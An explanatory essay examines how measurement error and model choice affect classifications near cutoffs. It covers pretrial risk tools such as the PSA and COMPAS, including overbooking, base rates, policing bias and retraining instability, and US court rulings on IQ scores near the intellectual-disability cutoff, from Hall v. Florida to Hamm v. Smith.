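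Lum, Boudin and Price (2020), in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, measured how consistently San Francisco's PSA forms were scored by writing a program that applied the city's rules to 1,916 records from a trial in 2016 and 2017. The program gave the same violence flag as the original form in 99.3% of cases and the same final recommendation in 97.4%. Nearly all the differences in recommendations came from one box of the city's grid that required extra judgement, which staff seem to have interpreted in different ways. Outside that box, agreement was 99.5%.

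These figures suggest that staff usually applied the city's rules correctly, but they don't measure the accuracy of the inputs. The researchers took the two scaled scores from the original forms without recalculating them. If staff had misread a jail sentence, the program would have used the resulting score, and its result would have matched the form. The study covered the same city and almost the same period as the 2017 mistake. A spokesman for the district attorney's office told NPR, in an article republished by KPBS, that the calculations had been inaccurate "on many occasions". The article gives no number, so the claim can't be compared with the 97.4%.

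### How often the booking charge changes the result

Lum and colleagues mainly wanted to measure the effect of *overbooking*, booking someone on more serious charges than the facts may warrant. Police in San Francisco had wide discretion, so an officer who found one illegal gun could book the person for three. Prosecutors were supposed to correct inflated charges but usually took about 48 hours to decide. The city produced the PSA within 24 hours so that low-risk people could leave jail quickly.

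In San Francisco, the charge could trigger the violence flag, as it does for the 23-year-old, and could also change the recommendation directly. Some charges, including robbery and murder, automatically led to "Release Not Recommended", the strictest result, as did any violent charge combined with the flag. Some others, including arson and misdemeanour stalking, raised the recommendation by one level, as did the flag when the charge wasn't violent. Booking the 23-year-old on a violent charge would therefore have led to the strictest recommendation, although both scaled scores would still have been 3.

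The researchers obtained 2,450 scanned forms from the public defender's office, removed duplicates and incomplete records, and matched the rest to court data. They calculated each recommendation twice, once with all the booking charges and once with only the charges that ended in a conviction. They report results for the 88.3% of cases in which every charge had been settled, about 1,690 people.

| Result | With booking charges | With conviction charges only |
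|---|---|---|
| Strictest recommendation because of the charge | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| Recommendation raised by one level | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| Violence flag | 20.2% | 9.3% |

Overall, 27.4% of people got a stricter recommendation with the booking charges than with the conviction charges. This is a large effect for one input, but it isn't the rate at which police choose the wrong charge, because a prosecutor may drop a true charge in return for a guilty plea to another, or fail to prove it. Some people had pleaded guilty only to charges from another case, and the researchers counted them as having no relevant convictions. Excluding those cases lowered the figures but left the overall picture similar. The study could also miss errors, because some people plead guilty to inflated charges, particularly if they are in jail, and the researchers treated those charges as accurate.

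The 27.4% is best read as the share of people whose recommendation was stricter because of charges that the courts did not later uphold. Nobody could have known all of this at the time, since a conviction can take months. Calculating a flip probability on the day of the arrest would require the probability that the evidence then available didn't support the charge, which the study doesn't estimate.

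Much of the effect also came from San Francisco's own rules, not the PSA's points. The booking charges added a violence flag for only 10.9% of people, so in at least 16.5% of cases the recommendation became stricter without a new flag. APPR now tells courts not to use automatic increases of this kind, though under its guide to the grid, courts may still advise judges to consider stricter conditions for serious violent charges. Some places still use automatic increases based on the charge. In Montana, a charge of assaulting a partner or family member moves a person from Level 1 to at least Level 2, even if the scores are low.

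The booking charges added a violence flag for 14.5% of Black defendants and 8.2% of others, but the shares that got a stricter final recommendation were almost the same (27.2% and 27.5%). Lum and colleagues explain that more of the Black defendants were already at one of the two strictest levels because of their scaled scores, and a recommendation already at the top can't become stricter. Unequal policing could have raised those scores, so the similar rates don't show that the errors were fair.

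Updating the score when prosecutors change the charge, as the manual instructs, should catch some of these errors within days. It won't catch them all because, as Lum and colleagues point out, the prosecutors' charges are often identical to the police's. Even when an error is caught, the person may already have spent the extra days in jail.

### Testing an answer when the weights are secret

All of these calculations depend on published points. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State, didn't have them when he needed to find out how much one answer mattered. His case involved parole rather than pretrial release, and it used a different tool, COMPAS, whose maker treated its weights as a trade secret. The lawyer Rebecca Wexler told his story in "Code of Silence" (*Washington Monthly*, 2017).

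Rodríguez was 16 when police arrested him for his part in an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. After 26 years in prison, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction and had spent years training service dogs. In July 2016 the board denied him parole, partly because COMPAS gave him a high risk score for prison misconduct. He noticed that the official who filled in his assessment had answered "yes" to question 19, which asked whether he appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues".

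A wrong answer might have had no effect on the score, so Rodríguez compared his results with those of other prisoners. He found a man whose answers matched his except on question 19. Another man, who also had a "yes" on that question, was reassessed with only that answer changed to "no", and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

These comparisons used the same one-change-at-a-time test as for the 23-year-old, but with real people instead of a point table. The second comparison is stronger because it compared the same man before and after the change. It doesn't prove that Rodríguez's own score would have fallen by seven points, since a secret formula might weight the same answer differently for different people. But it made a large effect very likely and gave him good reason to ask for a correction.

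In September 2016 a rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that the answer should be changed before the prisoner's next parole hearing, but nobody changed it. The board granted him parole in January 2017 with the same score, and he left prison in mid-May, according to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017). Because the board released him despite that score, it is impossible to be sure that the wrong answer caused the first refusal, though the board had cited the score as a significant concern.

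Rodríguez could do this only because other prisoners showed him their files. PSA reports must list the result for each of the nine factors along with the three scores, so a defence lawyer who receives one can look up the points and see within minutes whether a disputed entry changes a score.

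## Can a classification be stable and still be unreliable?

If a lawyer checks every fact behind a PSA violence flag and finds no mistakes, the flag isn't fragile, but it may still be a poor guide to whether the person will be violent. Even with a wide margin, the facts may predict violence only weakly, uneven policing may have distorted the record and the outcome that the tool predicts, or an equally accurate model might have given a different label.

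### Weak prediction

When violence is rare, most of the people a tool flags as "high risk for violence" will not be violent, even if every input is exact. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, by Marco Pollanen of Trent University, derives this from two quantities. One is the *base rate*, the share of released people arrested for a violent felony before trial, which is 2 to 5% in most US jurisdictions. The other is the *likelihood ratio*, the rate at which the tool flags people who go on to have a violent rearrest divided by the rate at which it flags everyone else.

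For example, if the base rate is 3%, 30 of 1,000 released people will be rearrested for a violent offense and 970 will not. If the tool flags 40% of the 30 and 10% of the 970, its likelihood ratio is 4. It flags 12 people correctly and 97 incorrectly, so only 11% of its 109 flags are right.

In symbols, let π be the base rate, s the share of people with a violent rearrest whom the tool flags, and q the share of everyone else whom it flags. Correct flags make up sπ of all cases and incorrect flags make up q(1 − π). Dividing one by the other gives

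odds that a flag is right = π/(1 − π) × s/q

The base-rate odds in the example are 3 to 97. A flag that is right half the time has odds of 1, so its likelihood ratio would have to be 97/3, or about 32. The formula applies to any way of flagging people, including a judge's intuition.

| Base rate | Ratio needed to be right 50% of the time | Ratio needed to be right 75% of the time | Share of flags that are right with a ratio of 4 |
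|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 297 | 4% |
| 2% | 49 | 147 | 8% |
| 3% | 32 | 97 | 11% |
| 5% | 19 | 57 | 17% |
| 10% | 9 | 27 | 31% |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 57% |

Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios of about 2 to 6. The most direct evidence comes from COMPAS scores and later arrests for 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS gave a high-risk violence label to 39.6% of the people rearrested for a violent offense and 9.2% of the others, a ratio of 4.3. The label was right 47% of the time, because the data set used a broad definition under which 17.3% of people had a violent rearrest. With the same ratio and a base rate of 3%, it would be right about 12% of the time. This projection assumes COMPAS would separate people equally well for the narrower outcome of a violent felony arrest before trial, an assumption Pollanen did not test.

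The evidence for other tools is less direct. Most validation studies report the *AUC*, the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has a rearrest than to one who doesn't. A Kentucky study of the PSA found an AUC of 0.64 to 0.66 for violence, and a review of 19 tools found a median of 0.68. An AUC gives only a rough idea of the likelihood ratio at a particular cutoff. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width and the AUC is 0.65, a cutoff that flags only 1% of the people without a violent rearrest has a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. That cutoff would also miss 96% of the people who do have one.

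The 11% in the example is an average over everyone the tool flags. A person far above the cutoff is probably more dangerous than one just above it, so a wide margin provides some information about the outcome, but not much if the tool is weak. In the bell-curve example, suppose a person's score is so high that only about one in 4,000 people without a violent rearrest would exceed it. At a base rate of 3%, that person would still have only about a 15% chance of a violent rearrest.

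More accurate inputs would help a little, because random errors blur the difference between the groups. If errors in the records cause a fifth of the variance in scores within each group, removing them all would raise the AUC from 0.65 to 0.67 and the likelihood ratio at the same strict cutoff from 3.7 to 4.3.

If only 11% of the people whom a tool rates at 40% risk are rearrested for a violent offense, developers can rescale the scores so that the stated risk is 11%. But the same people would still be above the cutoff, so the flags wouldn't be right any more often.

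A defender of these tools could reply that "high risk" was never meant to predict that the person will be violent. An 11% risk is nearly four times the average, which may well justify a court reminder or a regular check-in. Detention is harder to justify, since a court would have to jail about nine flagged people to prevent one from being rearrested for violence. The 50% benchmark is Pollanen's analogy with the legal standard "more likely than not", not a rule that courts apply. For federal detention on grounds of danger, the law requires "clear and convincing evidence", which federal judges in one survey put at about 75% on average. At a base rate of 3%, reaching 75% would take a likelihood ratio of 97.

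### People in jail cannot show what they would have done

Base rates come from people whom judges released. If judges detain the most dangerous people, the rate among all defendants could be higher, and the flags could be right more often than the formula suggests. Pollanen replies that a judge needs to know the risk if the person goes free, which is what the records of released people show. But those people are probably safer than defendants overall. Using their records therefore makes the limit look more severe than it is, although Pollanen says it makes the analysis conservative.

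The size of the effect is a better reply. Pollanen cites research by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, who used the near-random assignment of cases to judges and found that releasing borderline defendants raised violent crime by about 0.5 percentage points. This is weak evidence about people whom almost every judge would detain. But even if the true base rate were 6% instead of 3%, a flag would need a likelihood ratio of about 16 to be right half the time. And for the overall rate to reach 6% if judges detained a fifth of defendants, the detained group would need a violent rearrest rate of 18%, six times the rate among everyone else.

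Pollanen also argues that if detained people are far more dangerous, judges must be able to identify them without an algorithm. That doesn't follow if the judges saw the algorithm's scores before they decided.

The limit is much less severe for common outcomes. Between 20 and 30% of released people are arrested again for any offence, and at a rate of 25%, a ratio of 3 is enough for a flag to be right half the time. But an arrest for any offence is weaker evidence of danger, and it depends more on what the police do.

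### Heavier policing

A person's record depends on how closely police watch them as well as on what they do. Pollanen models this with two groups with the same rate of violence. A tool checks each person's record for ten yes-or-no risk factors, such as a pending charge, and flags anyone with enough of them. Future violent offenders have the same pattern of factors in both groups. Among everyone else, each factor appears in 15% of records in the lightly policed group and 35% in the heavily policed one, because police record more there.

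The tool finds 62.4% of the future violent offenders in each group, but it also flags 1.1% of the other people in the lightly policed group and 14.8% in the heavily policed one. At a base rate of 3%, its flags are right 64% of the time in the first group and 11% in the second. The difference in false flags is much larger than the difference in recorded factors because only people with many factors reach the cutoff, so a moderate rise in the average number of factors can push many more people over it. Pollanen calls the resulting limit on accuracy the *Surveillance Ceiling* and proves that, under these assumptions, the likelihood ratio is lower for the heavily policed group at every cutoff.

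The direction of this result is more credible than its size. In the example, the likelihood ratio for the lightly policed group is 57, about ten times Pollanen's upper estimate for real tools. The assumption that future violent offenders have the same records in both groups is also doubtful, because heavier policing would probably add factors to their records too. When Pollanen makes each factor 10% more common among violent offenders in the heavily policed group, the gap in accuracy narrows from about sixfold to fivefold.

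COMPAS data show a similar pattern. Black defendants in Broward County had 1.8 times as many risk factors on average as white defendants, but were falsely flagged for violence at 2.9 times the rate (14.2% against 4.9%). These figures don't show that policing caused the difference, because a cutoff that only people with many risk factors reach would amplify any difference in records, including one that came from behaviour.

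An ordinary error bar misses this problem because it assumes that a record is as likely to be too low as too high, while heavier policing pushes it upward. The extra entries may also be accurate. The invented pretrial tool gave the 24-year-old with five convictions a score of 0.80, with a standard uncertainty of 0.36, and the high-risk label was firm. If the same behaviour would have led to only two convictions in a lightly policed district, the score there would have been −0.10, or low risk. The difference of 0.90 is two and a half times the standard uncertainty. Yet a clerk who checked the database against the court files would find five genuine convictions, and a larger audit would only narrow the error bar.

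A nurse can correct a thermometer reading for a known error, but nobody knows how many of one person's convictions are due to heavier policing. Prosecutors can reduce an inflated booking charge, as in San Francisco, but there is no similar correction when someone is genuinely convicted of an offense that police would have missed elsewhere.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

Developers usually test a tool against later arrests, which can hide the effect of uneven policing. If 20% of released people in each of two districts commit a new crime, but police arrest 60% of those offenders in one district and 30% in the other, the rearrest rates are 12% and 6%. If people in the first district also have longer records, a tool can learn to rate them as twice as risky. Its predictions will then look accurate when tested against later arrests.

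According to *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), there is reason to believe that the chance of arrest after a minor offence differs by race, and minor offences make up most arrests in the available data. Researchers therefore often use arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes the choice between violent arrests, which are more meaningful but rarer, and arrests for any offence. It is hard to avoid both biased arrest data and wrong flags, because flags for violent arrest are usually wrong.

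Even for violent crime, arrest rates can differ by race. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Within the same state, arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for Black and white offenders. For robbery and assault, they were generally higher for white offenders, largely because police made arrests less often in places where more of the offenders were Black. The researchers suggest that police may put fewer resources into less serious violence against Black victims, or that communities with a history of over-policing may cooperate less with investigations.

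This suggests that arrests don't always overstate offending in Black communities. Police may record too many drug offences in a neighbourhood and solve too few of its robberies, so a single correction for "over-policing" could make some predictions worse. The study includes only crimes that police knew about, so it can't show how often unreported violence goes unpunished.

### A study without outcomes

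In *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models*, Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells (2023) tried to estimate errors in pretrial decisions without a reliable record of the outcome. They had 1,990 records from Prince William County, Virginia, for 2016 to 2019, split about evenly between Black and white defendants. Virginia's risk tool, the VPRAI, had recommended detention for 13.0% of these defendants, but judges detained 52.2%. The data did not include later crimes or missed court dates.

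The researchers treated "pretrial failure" (a new offence or a missed court date) as a hidden fact about each person, and the tool's recommendation and the judge's decision as two imperfect measurements of it. Their model estimates how this outcome depends on past missed court dates, unemployment, drug abuse and past violent arrests. It also estimates how often the tool and the judges were wrong about Black and white defendants. The calculation starts with a guess at each person's chance of failure, uses those guesses to estimate the error rates, then updates the guesses and repeats until the figures settle.

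| Estimate | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends detention for a person who would fail | 49.3% | 86.0% |
| Judge detains a person who would fail | 76.8% | 88.8% |
| Judge detains a person who would not fail | 39.7% | 51.4% |

The model also estimates that 17.9% of the defendants would fail and that the tool recommends release for 99.6% of the others. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues conclude that both the tool and the judges treated Black defendants more harshly, and that the judges made more errors than the tool.

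These figures depend heavily on assumptions that the data can't test. The calculation has two equally good solutions, one with "would fail" and "would not fail" swapped, so the researchers chose between them by assuming the tool does better than chance. They also assumed the four risk factors contain no errors, which they acknowledge is unlikely. If heavier policing had added violent arrests to a person's record, the model would count those arrests as evidence that the person would fail.

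A more serious problem is that the model assumes only race affects the tool's recommendation once the hidden outcome is fixed. But the VPRAI bases its recommendation on each person's charge, criminal history, employment and drug use, so two people who would both appear in court can get different recommendations because their records differ. The "hidden outcome" may partly be whatever the tool measures, which could explain why the tool seems almost never to recommend detention for someone who would not fail. The part of the model that predicts failure also leaves out race, so any real difference between the groups beyond the four factors could look like bias.

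The estimates for judges depend mainly on the 17.9% failure rate. If that rate is right, judges who detained 52.2% of defendants must have detained at least 42% of those who would not have failed, even if they also detained everyone who would have. If the true rate were much higher, many of those detentions would not have been mistakes. Judges detained 59.5% of the Black defendants and 45.0% of the white ones, a gap that can be measured without a model. But the Black defendants also had more missed court dates and violent arrests on record, so these figures alone do not show how much of the gap was unfair.

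Researchers usually correct an unreliable outcome by checking some cases against a better source. Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2025), in *COMBO and COMMA*, offer software for situations where no such source exists, and point out that collecting more of the same data does not easily solve the problem. Researchers can check missed court dates because courts record who appeared, but no comparable record exists for crimes that never led to an arrest.

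### Retraining the model

Even with exact inputs and a reliable outcome, the label can depend on chance events during training. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained each type of model 100 times on fresh samples of simulated data and applied all the versions to the same 10,000 cases. For each case, they calculated how often two versions gave different labels, using a risk cutoff of about 53%. The table gives the average disagreement rate for a logistic regression with 6 adjustable parameters and a neural network with 33,841.

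| True risk | Logistic regression, 500 training cases | Neural network, 500 training cases | Logistic regression, 5,000 training cases | Neural network, 5,000 training cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 30–40% | 2.6% | 12.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| 40–50% | 30.4% | 39.8% | 10.4% | 15.5% |
| 50–60% | 31.3% | 40.4% | 11.6% | 17.3% |
| 60–70% | 3.1% | 12.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
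| 70–80% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These percentages are not flip probabilities. If 28% of the versions call a person high risk and 72% call them low risk, two versions chosen at random will disagree about 40% of the time. The disagreement rate can barely exceed 50%.

Labels were least stable for cases near the cutoff, but being further away did not guarantee a stable label. Neural networks trained on 500 cases often disagreed with each other about people whose true risk was 13 to 23 percentage points below the cutoff, while those trained on 5,000 almost never did. Average accuracy would not have revealed the difference in stability between logistic regression and the neural networks. With 500 training cases, logistic regression was right 73.4% of the time and the neural networks 73.0%, and with 5,000 both were right 74.1% of the time.

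Miller and Blume also retrained the models on identical data, changing only the random numbers that set a network's starting point and the order in which it sees the cases. Logistic regression with a standard fitting method gave the same answer every time. For people with a true risk of 40 to 60%, the neural networks disagreed about 6 to 8% of the time when trained on 500 cases and 7 to 11% when trained on 5,000, so more data did not remove this instability. With 5,000 cases, the random numbers caused roughly as much disagreement as drawing new training data did, which fits Miller and Blume's statement that the two effects are comparable in size. With 500 cases, they caused no more than about a fifth as much.

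They repeated the comparison on data from a trial of heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. Neural networks again gave more variable risk estimates than logistic regression, especially for patients at high risk. But the treatment cutoff was also about 7%, so many of these patients could keep the same classification even if their estimated risk varied widely.

The PSA's points are fixed and public, so no one's score changes through retraining. But the developers could have chosen different points, which would have given some people different scores.

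### Other reasonable models

In an earlier paper, *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results* (2018), Coker, Rudin and King examined how much such choices could matter for individual defendants. They used the Broward County data to predict whether people would reoffend within two years. They fitted a support vector machine to 1,000 defendants and counted any other model of that type as reasonable if its training loss, a measure of how badly it fits the data, was within 5% of the lowest possible. For each remaining defendant, they searched for the reasonable models that gave the highest and lowest predictions.

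Reasonable models could predict either outcome for 75% of the 663 people with a COMPAS score of 3 out of 10, and for 67% of the 428 people with a score of 8.

This is a worst-case test, much like the robust radius. It shows that at least one reasonable model disagrees, but not what share of them do. The 5% limit is also a matter of judgement, and a stricter one would produce less disagreement.

A prediction can be wrong even when it does not depend on the choice of model. For 121 of the people with a COMPAS score of 8, every reasonable model predicted no new offence, but 94 of them (78%) reoffended. The prediction is puzzling because these people had almost nine prior offences on average. Coker and colleagues suggest that the data may have lacked part of their criminal history.

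A flip probability does not measure any of these problems, so each needs its own check.

| Cause | Check that can reveal it | Would better inputs help? |
|---|---|---|
| The facts predict the outcome weakly | Count how often flags at the cutoff in use turn out to be right | Slightly, by removing random errors. Large gains would need new and more informative facts |
| Heavier policing adds entries to some people's records | Compare the rate of false flags between areas with different levels of policing, using an outcome that does not depend on arrests | Correcting files would not help if the entries are accurate. Facts that depend less on policing might |
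| The recorded outcome differs from the real one | Compare arrests with another source, such as surveys of crime victims | No. Developers need better outcome data |
| Retraining changes the label | Retrain the model many times and compare the labels for each person | No. More training data or a simpler model can help |
| Equally reasonable models disagree | Search for the highest and lowest predictions among models with similar accuracy | Checking the same facts would not help. New facts might reduce the disagreement |

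## How have courts treated scores within measurement error of a cutoff?

American courts have argued for more than a decade about prisoners whose IQ scores lie a few points above a legal cutoff. The state may execute a person on one side of the cutoff but not on the other. An IQ test measures present ability rather than forecasting an event, so it resembles a risk tool only in that measurement error can put someone on the wrong side of a cutoff.

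The case law begins with *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), in which the Supreme Court held that executing people with intellectual disability is cruel and unusual punishment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) explains that the Court considered such people less blameworthy and harder to deter. The Court left the states to decide who qualifies, but it referred to medical definitions that require intellectual functioning well below average, serious difficulty with everyday skills such as communication and self-care (which clinicians call *adaptive deficits*), and onset before age 18. The usual cutoff for intellectual functioning is an IQ of about 70.

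### The standard error of an IQ test

IQ tests have an average score of 100 and a standard deviation of about 15, so 70 is two standard deviations below average. The standard deviation describes how much people differ from one another. The *standard error of measurement*, which is the standard uncertainty of a score, describes how far one person's score may lie from their true IQ, meaning the average they would get over many independent sittings.

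The leading case on measurement error near a cutoff is the Supreme Court's *Hall v. Florida* (2014). The opinion lists reasons why an IQ score can vary, including the person's health, practice from earlier tests, the examiner's manner and lucky guesses. It gives average standard errors of 2.16 and 2.30 points for two widely used tests. It also treats a score of 71 as a range from 66 to 76 with 95% confidence, which implies a standard error of about 2.5. A score of 71 is 1 point above the cutoff of 70, so the margin ratio is 0.4 and there is about a 34% chance that the person's true IQ is 70 or lower.

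### Hall v. Florida

Florida's courts ignored the possibility that measurement error had put Freddie Lee Hall's IQ scores above the state's cutoff of 70. Hall was on death row for a murder he committed in 1978. His teachers had repeatedly identified him as intellectually disabled, and several clinicians had testified that he was. He had taken nine IQ tests over 40 years, with scores from 60 to 80, but the sentencing court excluded the two scores below 70 for evidentiary reasons, which left seven between 71 and 80. Florida's Supreme Court had interpreted state law to bar defendants without a score of 70 or below from presenting any other evidence of disability, so Hall's claim failed.

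The US Supreme Court rejected this rule by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy wrote that Florida was wrong to treat the score as conclusive when experts would consider other evidence, and wrong to ignore the score's imprecision. "Intellectual disability is a condition, not a number," he wrote. A defendant whose score is within the test's margin of error must therefore be able to present other evidence, including evidence of adaptive deficits.

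The Supreme Court's decision in Hall in effect requires something like a guard band above the cutoff. If a defendant's score falls inside the band, a court has to consider other evidence before deciding whether the defendant is disabled. The Supreme Court did not forbid a cutoff of 70, and Kennedy wrote that Florida's statute could have been constitutional if the state's courts had taken the standard error into account. The Court did not decide whether Hall himself was disabled.

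In dissent, Justice Alito pointed out that the width of this band was unclear. The majority referred to scores of up to 75, but some of the professional guidance behind that figure assumed a standard error of 3 to 5 points. The standard error of Hall's latest test was 2.16, so a band of one standard error would end at about 72 and a band of two at about 74. Alito thought legislatures should choose the level of confidence.

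Alito also argued that the decision undermined the burden of proof. States may require a defendant to show that he is more likely than not to be disabled. By Alito's figures, if a test has a standard error of 2, the chance that the true IQ is 70 or below is about 17% for a score of 72 and about 2.5% for a score of 74, both far below 50%.

The rule only determines when a court must hear more evidence, while this objection treats it as a way to decide the case. A low probability of a mistake can justify a further check if the mistake would be serious enough, as when a clerk checks a doubtful conviction. A hearing costs much more than an hour of a clerk's time, but nobody can reverse a wrongful execution.

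Alito's better argument was that showing a man can't manage money or live alone doesn't reveal whether his IQ score was too high. A clerk who checks a conviction, by contrast, finds out whether the input was right. The law already lists adaptive deficits as a separate requirement, and Alito argued that if defendants must prove both a low IQ and adaptive deficits, strong evidence of the deficits cannot make up for a failure to prove the low IQ. He added that judgements about everyday functioning are largely subjective and could make death sentences less consistent.

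### Moore v. Texas

In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Supreme Court considered whether judges could use other facts about a defendant to decide where his true IQ lay within the error range. Bobby Moore had scored 74, with an error range of 69 to 79. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals had concluded that his true IQ was probably in the upper part of that range, because he might have been depressed when he took the test and had a reason to do badly, since a high score could lead to his execution.

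The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning, holding that other sources of imprecision cannot narrow a test's standard-error range. Because Moore's range reached 70 or below, the Texas court had to consider his adaptive functioning. The Texas court ruled against him again, but in 2019 the Supreme Court reversed that decision and found that he was intellectually disabled.

The rule makes sense for random errors, because an extra source of doubt should widen a range, not narrow it. A systematic error should instead shift the range. If depression lowers a person's score by 4 points, the whole range should move up by 4. But a judge who knows only that someone may have been depressed has no good way to choose the size of that correction, and an arbitrary one could easily decide the case.

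### Hamm v. Smith

Neither decision explained how to combine several scores. That question reached the Court in the case of Joseph Clifton Smith, whom an Alabama jury convicted of beating a man to death during a robbery in 1997. Under Alabama law, a defendant must show that his IQ is no higher than 70, that he has serious adaptive deficits and that both problems began in childhood. Smith had five scores, all above 70:

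| Test | Score | Range given in court |
|---|---|---|
| First test at school | 75 | – |
| Second test at school | 74 | – |
| 1998, for his sentencing | 72 | 69 to 75 |
| Test by a defence expert | 78 | 72 to 83 |
| Test by the state's expert | 74 | 70 to 79 |

These ranges come from the opinions in the Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) and are not directly comparable. The last two are 95% intervals, but the range for the score of 72 extends only one standard error (3 points) on each side, which corresponds to about 68% confidence. A 95% interval for that score would run from about 66 to 78.

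The evidence about Smith's abilities was also mixed. His lawyers said that he left school after seventh grade, and that at the time of the crime he did maths at kindergarten level and read at fourth-grade level (Associated Press, 2026). But he read at eleventh-grade level on a later test by his own expert.

The federal trial judge called Smith's case a "close case". The state's expert thought the scores together put Smith just above the range for intellectual disability. The judge acknowledged this evidence but did not find the scores high enough to dismiss the lowest as an outlier or to disregard measurement error. After also considering Smith's adaptive deficits, the judge found him intellectually disabled and set aside his death sentence.

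In 2023 the federal appeals court agreed. Its opinion seemed to mean that a defendant met the IQ requirement whenever the bottom of the error range for his lowest score was 70 or less. In 2024 the Supreme Court asked whether that was the rule. The appeals court said no, and explained that it had considered all the scores together with the expert testimony. Alabama appealed again, and the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether and how courts may consider the cumulative effect of several scores.

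On 21 May 2026, the justices dismissed the case by five votes to four without answering the question. The Associated Press reports that Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett joined the Court's three liberal members in the majority. The rulings in Smith's favour therefore stand, but the dismissal gives other courts no rule for combining scores.

Of the five justices in the majority, only Justices Sotomayor and Jackson gave their reasons, in a concurrence written by Sotomayor. Justice Alito wrote the main dissent, which Justice Thomas joined in full. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Gorsuch joined most of it, including the methods it proposes for combining scores, but not the section that criticises the lower courts' analysis of Smith's scores. Thomas also wrote separately that the Court should overrule *Atkins*.

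### Choosing a way to combine scores

Sotomayor thought this was the wrong case for choosing a method. Everyone agreed that the Constitution doesn't require a particular formula. Alabama suggested several, including the average, the median, a composite score and the highest score alone, but it had not asked the trial court to use any of them. None of the three experts had used them either. They had applied their clinical judgement to all the scores and the other evidence. Sotomayor called this approach "holistic" and found it consistent with *Hall*, *Moore* and professional guidance.

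Alito replied that without a method, a defendant's life could depend on which expert a judge happened to believe. He proposed three methods. An expert could calculate a composite score, which combines the tests into one estimate with its own error range. If the statistics for that weren't available, the court could use the median score, provided the 95% intervals of all the scores overlapped. An expert could also judge informally where the scores cluster. A court that used any reasonable method and found an IQ above 70 could reject the claim on that basis alone.

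These methods treat uncertainty differently. Alito would let a court reject the claim using a composite score only if the whole error range were above 70, but using the median if the median itself were above 70. Suppose a defendant scores 71 on three tests, each with an independent standard error of 2.5. The median is 71, so the court could reject the claim. But the standard error of the average is about 1.4, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 68 to 74. If a composite score had a similar interval, the court could not reject the claim on the scores alone. The choice of method could therefore decide whether the defendant gets to present other evidence.

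Alito was right to criticise a rule based on the lowest score, because a person who takes more tests has more chances to get an unusually low result. Suppose a defendant meets the IQ requirement if any score is 75 or lower, and each test again has an independent standard error of 2.5. Someone with a true IQ of 77 has a 21% chance of meeting the requirement with one test and a 70% chance with five. One of Alabama's suggestions, relying on the highest score alone, has the same problem in reverse. Someone with a true IQ of 68 has a 21% chance of scoring above 70 on one test and a 70% chance of scoring above 70 on at least one of five.

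Alito also argued that higher scores are usually more accurate, because anxiety, lack of sleep or deliberate failure can lower a score but there is no reason a score would be too high. This is hard to reconcile with the lucky guesses and practice effects listed in *Hall*. It also conflicts with his argument that the middle of an error range is more likely to be right than its ends because scores form a bell curve around the true IQ. If errors mostly lowered scores, the curve would not be centred on the true IQ.

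Sotomayor cited the opposite claim from the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, a professional body. The association had told the Court that when several scores are far below 100, the true score is probably even lower because of regression to the mean. Regression to the mean usually moves the best estimate towards 100, as in the population correction described earlier.

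A different argument for the association's conclusion is that few people do badly on all of several tests, so an average of 74.6 across five tests is rarer than a score of 74.6 on one. If the correlation between each pair of tests is 0.9, a composite on the usual IQ scale would be about 73.5. Sotomayor cited the disagreement as a reason for the justices not to choose a method before experts and lower courts had examined the alternatives.

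### Do more tests make the result certain?

Before the argument, Alabama contended that any one score might be wrong, but that a person who repeatedly scores in the mid-70s probably has a true IQ above 70, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court to Review How IQ Scores May Redefine Intellectual Disability*. Alito had made a similar point in *Hall*, where Florida let defendants take as many tests as they liked.

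Kennedy answered in 2014 that the test itself might be flawed, or that examiners might give it in a consistently flawed way, so several tests could produce similar wrong scores. Alito objected that by this reasoning even scores of 90 or 100 would prove nothing, and that courts should disregard flawed tests. But the size of the error matters, because a shared error of 3 points could explain a score of 72 but not one of 90.

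Smith's five scores average 74.6. If each test had an independent standard error of 2.5, the standard error of the average would be 2.5/√5, or about 1.1, and the average would be more than four standard errors above 70. The standard error of 2.5 is invented, so this result is not an estimate of Smith's IQ.

Now suppose that part of the error is the same on every test. The standard error of the average becomes

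√(shared² + separate²/n)

where "shared" is the standard uncertainty of the common error, "separate" is the standard uncertainty of the error that varies from test to test, and n is the number of tests. If the shared part is 2.0, the separate part must be 1.5 for each test to have a total standard error of 2.5, since 2.0² + 1.5² = 2.5². The standard error of the average of five tests is then √(4 + 2.25/5), or about 2.1. A hundred tests would barely reduce it below that, because the shared part stays at 2.0.

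A shared error can also have a known direction. IQ tests compare a person's answers with those of a reference group, and a group tested long ago may have done worse than people do now. If these outdated norms make all five scores 3 points too high, the corrected average is 71.6.

| Assumption | Best estimate | Standard error | Margin ratio | Chance that true IQ is below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
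| All errors independent | 74.6 | 1.1 | 4.1 | About 1 in 50,000 |
| Error of 2.0 shared by all tests | 74.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.5% |
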